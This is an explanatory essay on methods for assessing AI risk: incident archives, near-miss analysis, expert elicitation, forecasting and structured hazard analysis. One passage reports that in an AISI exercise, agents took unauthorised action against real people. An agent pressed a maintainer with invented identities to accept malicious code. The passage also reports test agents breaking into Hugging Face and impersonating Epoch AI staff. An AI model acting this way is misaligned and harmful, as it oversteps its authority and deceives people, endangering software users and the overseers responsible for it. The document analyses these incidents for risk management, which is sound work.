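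Companies that disclose few types of risk will, by chance alone, have many incidents of types they didn't disclose. Shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year estimates this effect. By chance, companies would already have disclosed the type for 29 percent of the harms to society, but they had actually done so for only 1 percent.

For 1,049 incidents, companies had not disclosed the type of risk in advance, and they disclosed it afterwards for only 99 of these. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of all the matched incidents.

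However, a company may leave a known harm out of its filing because it would cost investors nothing, and the study cannot distinguish this from a harm that nobody at the company thought of. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, and language models did most of the coding, although they agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. On the other hand, the matching was generous, since a vague sentence about a company's AI as a whole could count as disclosure. Even if a mention of any AI harm had counted, companies would still have missed 26 percent of the incidents.

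Companies missed 68 percent of all incidents in 2022 but 26 percent in the first half of 2026. The share of harms to society that they missed barely changed, from 99 percent before 2024 to 96 percent since. An assessor who takes a list of risks from company filings will therefore cover malfunctions reasonably well but miss almost all harms to society.

Archives can also show which factors beyond the model itself an assessment should include. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 incidents, about 86 percent of them from the OECD monitor, in which an AI system harmed a child or plausibly could have. Two researchers labelled each incident with the harm to the child, any wider harm and the failure that most directly led to the incident. In 779 incidents that failure was in how people had designed, deployed or governed the product, and in 297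 it was misuse. It was the technical behaviour of the model in only 196, or 15 percent.

In one of the cases, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. False alarms are ordinary errors, but this one became dangerous because no person had to confirm it before armed police responded. A team that tested only the detector would have recorded false alarms in its risk register but missed how the police might respond to one.

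The 15 percent figure is rough because coders could choose only one failure per incident, even when several had contributed, and they often disagreed. Their agreement on failures was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions. The study is also biased by its reliance on news reports, which are more likely to cover shocking events than a child's slow dependence on a chatbot.

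An empty category in an incident codebook is only a reason to ask whether the harm could happen, not proof that it is unprecedented. Jiao and colleagues found no cases of some harms in their codebook, including damage to critical infrastructure. But they also found none of "anxiety / distress", and it is hard to believe that no child in 1,331 incidents felt anxious. Coders could record only one harm to the child per incident and probably chose a related label instead.

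### How likely is the next case to be new?

An archive can give some idea of how incomplete it is. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the central idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken codes during the war. Suppose an archive holds N cases, and N₁ kinds of harm appear in it exactly once. Then:

P(the next case is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

To see why, we can remove one case from the archive and look for another of the same kind among the rest. If its kind appeared only once, we will find no match, and the case would have been new to anyone who had seen only the others. Repeating this for every case gives N₁ surprises in N attempts.

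Suppose the hospitals pool their incident reports with others and have 200 cases, in which 12 kinds of harm appear only once. The chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 12/200, or 6 percent, so the team should expect up to three new kinds in the next 50 reports. This gives the team a number for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

The result depends on how finely the team divides harms into kinds. In the study of children, the 1,219 incidents labeled by the harm to the child fall into eleven broad categories. One category has a single case, so the formula gives a less than 0.1 percent chance of a new kind. But a harm that surprised everyone would probably still fit under a heading as broad as "psychological". The calculation also leaves out another 112 incidents, and any new kinds of harm among them, because the news reports lacked the detail needed to assign a category.

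Biased reporting weakens the method further, because the formula assumes that the next case will be reported in the same way as the earlier ones. It estimates the chance that the next *report* will describe a new kind of harm. A kind of harm that is never recorded adds nothing to N₁, however common it is. If an editor searches one country's press and adds 100 similar faked videos, the hospitals' estimate drops from 6 percent to 4 percent (12/300), although the underlying risks have not changed. Duplicates distort the estimate more. If six of the 12 single cases get a second entry because a newspaper returned to the story, N₁ falls to six and the estimate to about 3 percent.

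These errors all make the archive look more complete than it is. A high result is therefore a useful sign that the archive is incomplete, but a low result doesn't show that it is nearly complete. The method works better on a hospital's own log, where staff report every error by the same rules, than on an archive of news stories.

### Adding up near misses

A near miss can show how an accident would unfold before anyone is hurt. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

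The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979 to learn from events that could have led to an accident. Analysts take an event that a plant has reported, keep the failures that happened, and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. This is the event's *conditional probability* of damage to the reactor core. The programme treats an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of how many accidents to expect over the period, even if none occurred.

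The hospitals could do the same. Suppose that in six months five tenfold overdoses get past both the doctor and the pharmacy alarm, and a nurse catches each one at the bedside. Three happen during the day, when nurses miss about one such error in ten, and two happen at night, when they miss one in four. The expected number of overdoses reaching patients in six months is then 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.8, or about 1.6 a year. The accident record alone is much less informative. It contains no accidents, so by the rule of three any rate up to about three in six months remains plausible.

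The team has to score every event from the same point in the chain, or it will count the same danger more than once. If doctors accept 1,000 wrong doses, and the alarm and the nurse each miss one in ten, the expected number of overdoses is 10. An analyst who scores each event by the safeguards still left would get 28, nearly three times too high. The 900 errors the alarm catches add 9, because each had a 1 in 100 chance that both checks would have failed. The 90 errors nurses catch add another 9, because each had a 1 in 10 chance of being missed. The 10 actual overdoses make up the rest. Scoring only the 100 errors that got past the alarm, at 1 in 10 each, gives the correct total of 10.

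Public archives of AI incidents are poorly suited to this kind of analysis. American nuclear plants have to report their failures to the regulator, but the AI archives draw on news reports, which are unlikely to mention an error that a nurse caught. Analysts also need to know which safeguards remained and how reliable they were, and Richards and colleagues report that news coverage generally lacks such technical detail. The AI Incident Database has invited developers and the organisations that use their systems to fill the gap by responding publicly, but only 5.8 percent of new incidents had received a response by March 2025.

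The first death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving car was unusually well documented. Official investigators published their findings, and a researcher identified 24 sources of risk from the available reports. Without such an investigation, people can find it difficult to agree even on how bad an event was. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks that about a fifth of a language model's severity ratings for cases in the AI Incident Database differed from a human's by one or two points. A conditional probability based on the same reports would be even less certain.

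### Asking how an event could have ended worse

An assessor who lacks these probabilities can still learn from a near miss by asking how it could have turned into a disaster. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, calls this a *downward counterfactual*. He helped to set out the method in *Reimagining history* (2017), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The assessor lists the things that limited the harm, changes one at a time and follows what would have happened next. People tend instead to think about how an accident could have been avoided, and they often stop thinking about an event that ended well.

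Researchers who code AI incidents already do a simple version of this. In one case from the study by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down. The coders did not know whether this was the right decision, so they assumed the worst case, that it was wrong. Jiao and colleagues similarly flagged plausible worst cases, but their coders agreed only moderately on the flags. A team that uses this method should therefore record which facts it changed, so that others can judge whether the change is realistic.

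The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, recorded a near miss from July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. He refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that an outsider had warned him that the code was malicious. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

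The table changes one of the limiting facts in each row.

| What limited the harm | What could have been different | How it might have ended |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider spotted the malicious code | Nobody else looks at it | The maintainer has to decide alone, while several invented people urge him to accept |
| The maintainer refused | A busier maintainer accepts | People who install the next version run the malicious code |
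| AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic | The traffic looks ordinary | The agent keeps going and approaches other projects |
| The agent was part of one small test | A company gives thousands of customers an equally unrestricted agent | Many maintainers face such pressure at once, and one mistake is enough |

Some rows are more plausible than others. The first two require only a small change in what one person did on one day, and AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on human vigilance. The third is also a modest change, since AISI was relying on general security monitoring and had nothing built to watch the exercise as it ran. The last row would require a company to release the agent without the usual filters, and AISI stresses that nobody could buy the models in the configurations it tested. Serious harm from a test is not far-fetched, though,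 since about two weeks earlier agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

Any organisation that tests agents can add the second row directly to its risk register. The risk source is a test that combines open internet access with no live monitoring. The event is that an outsider accepts malicious code from an agent, and the consequence is that whoever installs the software may lose data or control of their systems. The entry also helps identify controls that do not depend on a volunteer noticing the problem. AISI, for example, is now restricting internet access within its exercises and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

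The exercise does not give a probability for any of these outcomes. AISI saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, and it does not yet know when the agent understood that its targets were real. The method also requires a past event described publicly in enough detail to show what limited the harm. AISI published that detail, but most organisations in the archives have not.

AISI published its account in August, and other organisations that test agents could have added the same entry to their registers then. In late October, agents in a test by the firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. The AI Incident Database lists the case as number 1828.

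## What can domain experts add, and how reliable are they?

An archive can only hold harms that have already happened, but an expert who knows how a kind of accident works can identify it before the first case. People with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking it every day by mistake. A pharmacist on the hospitals' risk team would know this, and would notice that the dosing assistant proposes both how much of a drug to give and how often, while the pharmacy alarm checks only the size of the dose. A daily order for a weekly drug could pass without an alarm, so the team can add that pathway to its register.

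Her colleagues will then ask how likely the error is, and she may know little more about that than they do.

### Naming a harm and estimating its probability are different skills

Naming a harm requires an expert to know how it comes about, but estimating its probability also requires her to know how often each step happens, including on hospital wards she never visits. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from other industries and treated the two tasks separately. For identifying risks, they chose scenario analysis, taxonomies and diagrams that trace a risk back to its sources. For analysing risks already identified, they strongly recommended the Delphi technique, a way of collecting expert forecasts.

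A biology trial shows how far apart the two skills can be. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks that matter for reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions on general questions) to predict, before the results were in, what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

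| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and made the worst predictions. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one small survey. The gap between the virologists and everyone else fell just short of statistical significance in the forecasts for novices with language models, and well short in the forecasts for novices with only the internet. The trial was also small, with about five people succeeding in one group and four in the other. It did not ask anyone to name a harm, but it is a clear case in which knowing how a procedure works did not help people predict how many others would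 manage it.

A risk team should therefore treat the errors experts name differently from the probabilities they assign. If one pharmacist in ten names the methotrexate error, the team should add it to the risk register, because the other nine have not shown that it cannot happen. The team should investigate the disagreement if one pharmacist puts the error's probability at 50 percent and the other nine put it at 1 in 10,000.

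### How a Delphi study and the IDEA protocol work

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in two or more rounds, without meeting. In each round, every expert privately sends a coordinator an estimate and the reasons for it. Between rounds, the coordinator shows everyone the spread of estimates and the reasons, without names. The coordinator reports the spread from the last round.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior pharmacist to contradict a professor. Exchanging reasons also lets experts learn from each other. A doctor who had estimated the probability of the methotrexate error at one in a million might raise that estimate after learning that the alarm doesn't account for frequency. Some disagreements disappear because the experts had only interpreted the question differently. But experts can also move their estimates towards the middle simply because most of the others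 are there, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts talk to each other. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers and leads a discussion of the evidence and the question's meaning. Afterwards, each expert privately answers again. The group does not have to agree, and the analyst usually takes a simple average.

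Before averaging the ranges, the analyst converts them all to the same confidence level. Suppose a nurse expects tenfold overdoses to happen 10 times next year and is 60 percent sure that the number will fall between 6 and 16. To get a 90 percent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 4 to 19. This calculation treats her stated confidence as accurate, although people are often overconfident.

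Training can also distort the shape of the distribution an expert gives. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports that experts often felt obliged to give a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution because they had seen so many in statistics courses. The statisticians running the elicitations now show experts lopsided examples first. This matters for severe outcomes, where the worst result may be very far from the most likely one, which may be no harm at all.

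### How Cooke's model weights experts

Averaging gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. The mathematician Roger Cooke's *classical model*, from *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), bases each expert's influence on their answers to a test. The analyst asks *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. In the hospitals, the analyst might ask how many orders for children the pharmacy sent back last March.

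For each question, an expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, meaning she thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the lowest number, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one and a 5 percent chance of being above the highest. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is perfectly calibrated, the intervals will on average contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values, which is 1, 9, 9 and 1 of them for 20 seed questions.

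| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Let pᵢ be the expected share of correct answers in interval i and sᵢ the observed share. The mismatch is I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). If the expert is well calibrated and there are N questions, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. Half of the correct answers fell outside Expert B's ranges, which should have contained nine in ten, so B's score is close to zero.

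Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave very wide ranges, so the model also calculates an *information score*, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and the analyst can give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Expert B would get little weight even with narrow ranges, because Expert B's calibration score is thousands of times lower than Expert A's. For the questions the analyst cannot answer, the final answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

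If nobody has recorded a case of the outcome, the seed questions must be about something else. The hospitals could score experts on ordinary dosing errors and use those scores to weight their estimates for an attack with a hidden instruction, but the scores would measure only how well each expert understands dosing errors, and someone who knows how many orders the pharmacy returns may know nothing about attackers.

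More seed questions would not solve this, because small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose two experts estimate the chances of 20 unrelated accidents next year. One gives each accident a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the other says 1 in 100,000. Even if the first expert is right, there is a 98 percent chance that none of the accidents will happen, and the year's results would then give little evidence about which expert is right.

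The weights are more useful for the parts of a pathway that have records. The hospitals can score experts' estimates of how often doctors accept a wrong dose and how often nurses miss one, then use the experts' weighted estimates for those steps on a new ward. The analyst still has to judge whether these failures tend to occur together.

### What 272 experts said about AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only those of the 24 kinds of AI risk that they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

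For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies continue as before and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

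For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimated probability of catastrophe if nothing changes was at least 10 percent. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
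| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Even with mitigations, none of the 24 fell below 5 percent. If the 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and they did not ask the experts for a combined probability. The categories also overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both of the first two rows.

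In a footnote, they explain that the figures describe "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that 10 percent is only a reference level for comparing risks. Slightly different definitions of the levels could move a risk above or below 10 percent. But in their discussion, they compare the 10 percent figures with the limits that other industries set for tolerable risk, and call for urgent action. That comparison is valid only if the figures are roughly accurate as probabilities, which is not claimed in the footnote.

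### Does the scale itself raise the numbers?

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people's probabilities are biased towards an even split across whatever categories the questioner offers. They suggested that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. For example, an even split of 100 points over five severity levels would give 20 to catastrophe.

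A simple version of this idea treats each answer as a mixture of an even split and what the person believes:

reported probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × believed probability

If w is one quarter, an expert who thinks catastrophe is impossible and one who gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance will both report about 5 percent. A bias of that size could explain why no risk fell below 5 percent. The highest average in the study, 21.5 percent, is also close to an even share. Neither fact proves that the experts were biased, since these figures could reflect their actual beliefs.

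There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found a weaker bias in people with relevant experience, although it studied choices and allocations, not probabilities. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a recent replication of related work, supports the bias but finds that it depends more on context than expected. In the Delphi study, mitigations cut the figure for dangerous capabilities by about 10 points, and the scale cannot explain that drop because it had five levels both times. Researchers could test for the bias directly by giving half the panel a scale that splits "catastrophic" into two levels and checking whether those two together receive more points than the single level does from the other half.

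The definition of catastrophe may matter more than the number of levels. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the results, listed ten types of harm on the scale, from physical injury to loss of privacy, and told experts to use the highest level reached by any type. An expert who expected no deaths could still put many points on catastrophe because of financial damage. One panellist wrote that it would be hard to keep damage from biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that would reach the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe without any single disaster. The wording of the question leaves unclear whether experts should add up damage across years.

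Averaging raises the figure further when a few people give very high answers. If 80 experts say 1 percent and 20 say 50 percent, the average is 10.8 percent, while the median is 1 percent. Saeri and colleagues report averages and note that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the extremes.

Even the format of the answer can change estimates enormously. When the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies predictions, asked members of the public about human extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute staff member expected a smaller effect among the specialists and superforecasters it had recruited, because they had thought about the questions before or were more used to probabilities. At the time, the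 institute had tested the effect only on the public.

### Specialists and superforecasters disagree

In a tournament held between June and October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 9 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. In the tournament's full report, the median estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI was 12 percent among AI specialists and about 2 percent among superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

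The participants had four months to argue and could earn money by persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters moved the other group much. Several participants blamed the format, which relied on slow written comments among people who barely knew each other. Recruitment may also explain part of the gap between the groups, since 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

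By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters' error was larger, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. Because the superforecasters were also more optimistic about avoiding an AI catastrophe, this weakens the case for simply trusting them. But it does not show that the specialists were right about catastrophe, since a model can score well on a mathematics test without being dangerous.

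People do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for several AI benchmarks in 2025 were close to the results. The exception was a cybersecurity test on which models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Some respondents had relied on the test's reputation for difficulty instead of extending the existing trend.

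Experts and forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would gain skills relevant to biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

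If the experts' answers were consistent, their estimate should then have risen from 0.3 percent to about 1.5 percent. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed their 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak, the median was again 0.3 percent. This suggests that the fivefold increase was a poor guide to how experts would react when the condition was met. It does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the panel was different and the definition slightly broader.

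The experts had been too slow to expect success on a written test, but in the laboratory trial the models helped novices far less than most forecasters had expected. After seeing the result, the 65 people who took a second survey lowered their median estimate for the outbreak slightly, to 0.2 percent. They also expected only 7 percent of novices with language models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. A team that treats written test results as a measure of success in the laboratory will probably misjudge the danger.

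### Are such probabilities worth having?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on numbers like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past cases, but AI has never caused human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no other class of events similar enough to count instead. An astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physical laws, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which others can trust only if the forecaster has a relevant record, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on ordinary questions is relevant.

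Common scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for overestimating the chance of very rare events. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million. Her estimate is 10,000 times too high, but the error adds only about 0.0001 to her average penalty. Giving a fair coin a 60 percent chance of landing heads adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. She could therefore overestimate the chance of every rare disaster and still have an excellent record.

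Specialists and superforecasters both clearly beat the public on the 38 settled questions, so their judgement evidently contains some information. A government that refuses to use a number also still has to decide what to do, and its decision will imply some view of the risk. These are good reasons not to dismiss expert forecasts, but the settled questions covered a few years and did not test whether anyone can tell a catastrophe with a 1 in 100 chance from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

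Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates. Experts can help find these if the team asks them whether a risk is high enough to justify a policy. Suppose a maximum dose that nobody can override costs the hospitals £20,000 a year, and they would pay £2 million to prevent a death. The limit is worth its cost if it would prevent at least one death in a hundred years. An expert who puts the yearly chance of such a death at 2 percent and one who puts it at 12 percent should both recommend the limit. If the experts' estimates fall on both sides of 1 percent, the team has to resolve whether the chance is above or below that figure.

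This helps less with catastrophes, where estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand and controls may be very expensive. An honest register entry for a catastrophe is a range, with the reasons for each end and who gave them.

### Who should be on the panel

Suppose each of ten experts has a 20 percent chance of thinking of a particular harm. If their chances are independent, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of them will name it. If all ten had the same training and tend to miss the same things, that chance could be close to 20 percent. Adding a different kind of expert therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind, even if the new expert is no better at estimating probabilities.

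By this standard, the panel of 272 had gaps. Members needed at least two years in a relevant AI role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Those rules would exclude most nurses and pharmacists, and most people who have been denied a loan by an AI system. Of the 211 members whose region is known, 79 percent came from Europe or North America and two people came from Africa. Yet the panel judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks.

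The panel's written comments do show what specialist knowledge can add. One member described a formula that estimates how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups, so those patients are less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The comment appears under the heading "Unequal performance across groups", which doesn't suggest that patients could die.

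Evidence that affected people notice what developers miss comes mostly from older systems. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, found that face-detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), reported error rates of at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

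In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining Perspective, a Google system that rates how toxic online comments are. The participants found problems that professional audits had already identified, as well as some that had received little attention, such as the system flagging slurs that the groups they targeted have reclaimed.

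Both studies concern errors that were common once someone looked in the right place, so they are weaker evidence about rare deaths, which even the people most at risk may never have seen. To identify how such deaths could happen, the hospitals need people who know how the parts of the system connect. A night nurse knows which checks people skip when a ward is short-staffed, and the technician who maintains the pharmacy software knows that the alarm learns from recent orders. A security specialist would ask who can get a letter into a patient's record. The parent of a child with a rare disease may know that the child's normal dose would look like an error to everybody else.

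The people who know a system best have often helped to build or choose it. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development* says that such experts are likely to be too optimistic without realising it, and describes trying to include some who are independent of the project. It acknowledges that there is no ideal balance between expertise and impartiality. Independent experts may ask questions that the project team has stopped asking, but they will need the team's knowledge to answer them.

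Someone also has to act on what the panel says. Before a ChatGPT update in 2025, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. Vague unease is easy to overrule, so a facilitator should ask the person who voices it what might happen and to whom. The facilitator should write the answer in the register before anyone discusses how likely it is.

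## How does structured hazard analysis find outcomes nobody has seen?

Even a well-chosen panel can miss a harm if each member knows only part of how it would happen. In the hospitals, the pharmacy technician and the doctors each know one of the facts that let the usual dose drift upwards, but neither has a reason to mention it to the other. *Hazard analysis* is a structured search of a system's design and use for ways it could cause harm. The team works through the same questions for every part of the system, so such facts can come up even when nobody suspects they matter.

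Structured hazard analysis examines how the system works, so it doesn't need a past case. An engineer who sees a boiler with no relief valve can tell that it might burst, even if no boiler of that design ever has. Some techniques start from a departure from the plan, some from a broken part, and others from a feared outcome or an unsafe command.

### Guidewords, broken parts and fishbones

Chemical engineers devised the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for plants where liquids and gases flow through pipes. A team divides the plant into sections and writes down what should happen in each. It then applies a list of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "late", to find possible departures from the plan. For a pipe, "more" might mean too much pressure. The team asks what could cause each departure and what would follow. The table shows some guidewords applied to the step where a doctor's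 order goes to the pharmacy.

| Guideword | Departure from the plan | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The order never arrives | A patient with a blood infection gets no antibiotic |
| More | The order arrives with an extra zero | The patient receives ten times the right dose |
| Late | The order arrives after the patient's kidneys have begun to fail | A dose that was safe in the morning does harm in the evening |
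| As well as | The new order arrives, but the old one stays active | The patient receives both doses |
| Other than | The order reaches another patient's record | Two patients receive the wrong treatment |

In an open discussion, people might think of missing and mistaken orders but overlook the case in the "as well as" row, where both orders were correct when the doctor wrote them. This thoroughness takes time, since 40 sections and ten guidewords give 400 combinations to discuss.

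HAZOP also needs a clear statement of what each section of a system should do. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using it partly for this reason in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which studied how an AI company could lose control of agents that write its software. HAZOP looks for departures from a plan, such as a pharmacy order going to the wrong destination, and a chatbot that will help with anything has no comparable plan.

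The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is related to HAZOP but faster. A facilitator takes the team through a whole procedure with questions that begin "What if" or "How could", using a short list of topics such as timing, staffing and equipment. Someone might ask, "What if two doctors open the same record at once?" The team covers more in a day than it would with HAZOP, but in less detail, and it relies more on what its members already know. They are unlikely to ask what happens if the pharmacy's "usual dose" drifts unless one of them knows that it can.

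In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which military engineers were using by the 1940s, the team lists every component, the ways it could fail and the effect of each failure. For example, the hospitals should know before the alarm's server first crashes whether orders will wait or go through unchecked. But the team considers one component at a time, and a combination of failures caused the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. FMEA also doesn't cover harm that happens when nothing has failed.

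In the fishbone method, a team works backwards from a feared outcome. It writes the outcome at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, draws a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment and procedures, and keeps asking "why?" along each bone. Starting from "a patient receives ten times the right dose", the team might arrive at a keypad that repeats zeros, or a night shift with too few nurses for a second check. Koessler and Schuett recommend the method to AI companies because it is simple and quick, but they warn that a team that leaves out a category will miss the causes in it. The diagram also shows causes as straight chains, so it can't show an effect feeding back into its own cause. The team also has to name the outcome before it can start.

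### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, can handle feedback loops and reveal harm that occurs when nothing breaks. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who argued in the early 2000s that accidents can come from interactions among people, software and machines that each work as designed. She sees safety as a matter of control, meaning that somebody or something has to keep the system within safe limits. The analyst looks for ways they might not do so.

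The analysis has four steps:

1. The team lists the *losses* it wants to prevent, such as deaths, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. It draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a piece of software or an organisation.
3. For each command, it looks for circumstances in which giving the command, or failing to give it, would be unsafe. These are *unsafe control actions*.
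4. For each unsafe control action, it works out why it might happen. The answers are *loss scenarios*.

The official STPA handbook calls the dangerous states in step 1 "hazards", though "hazardous states" would be clearer. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains that such a state leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. An aircraft leaving the runway is a hazard in this sense, but high voltage is not, even though it is a hazard in the ordinary sense.

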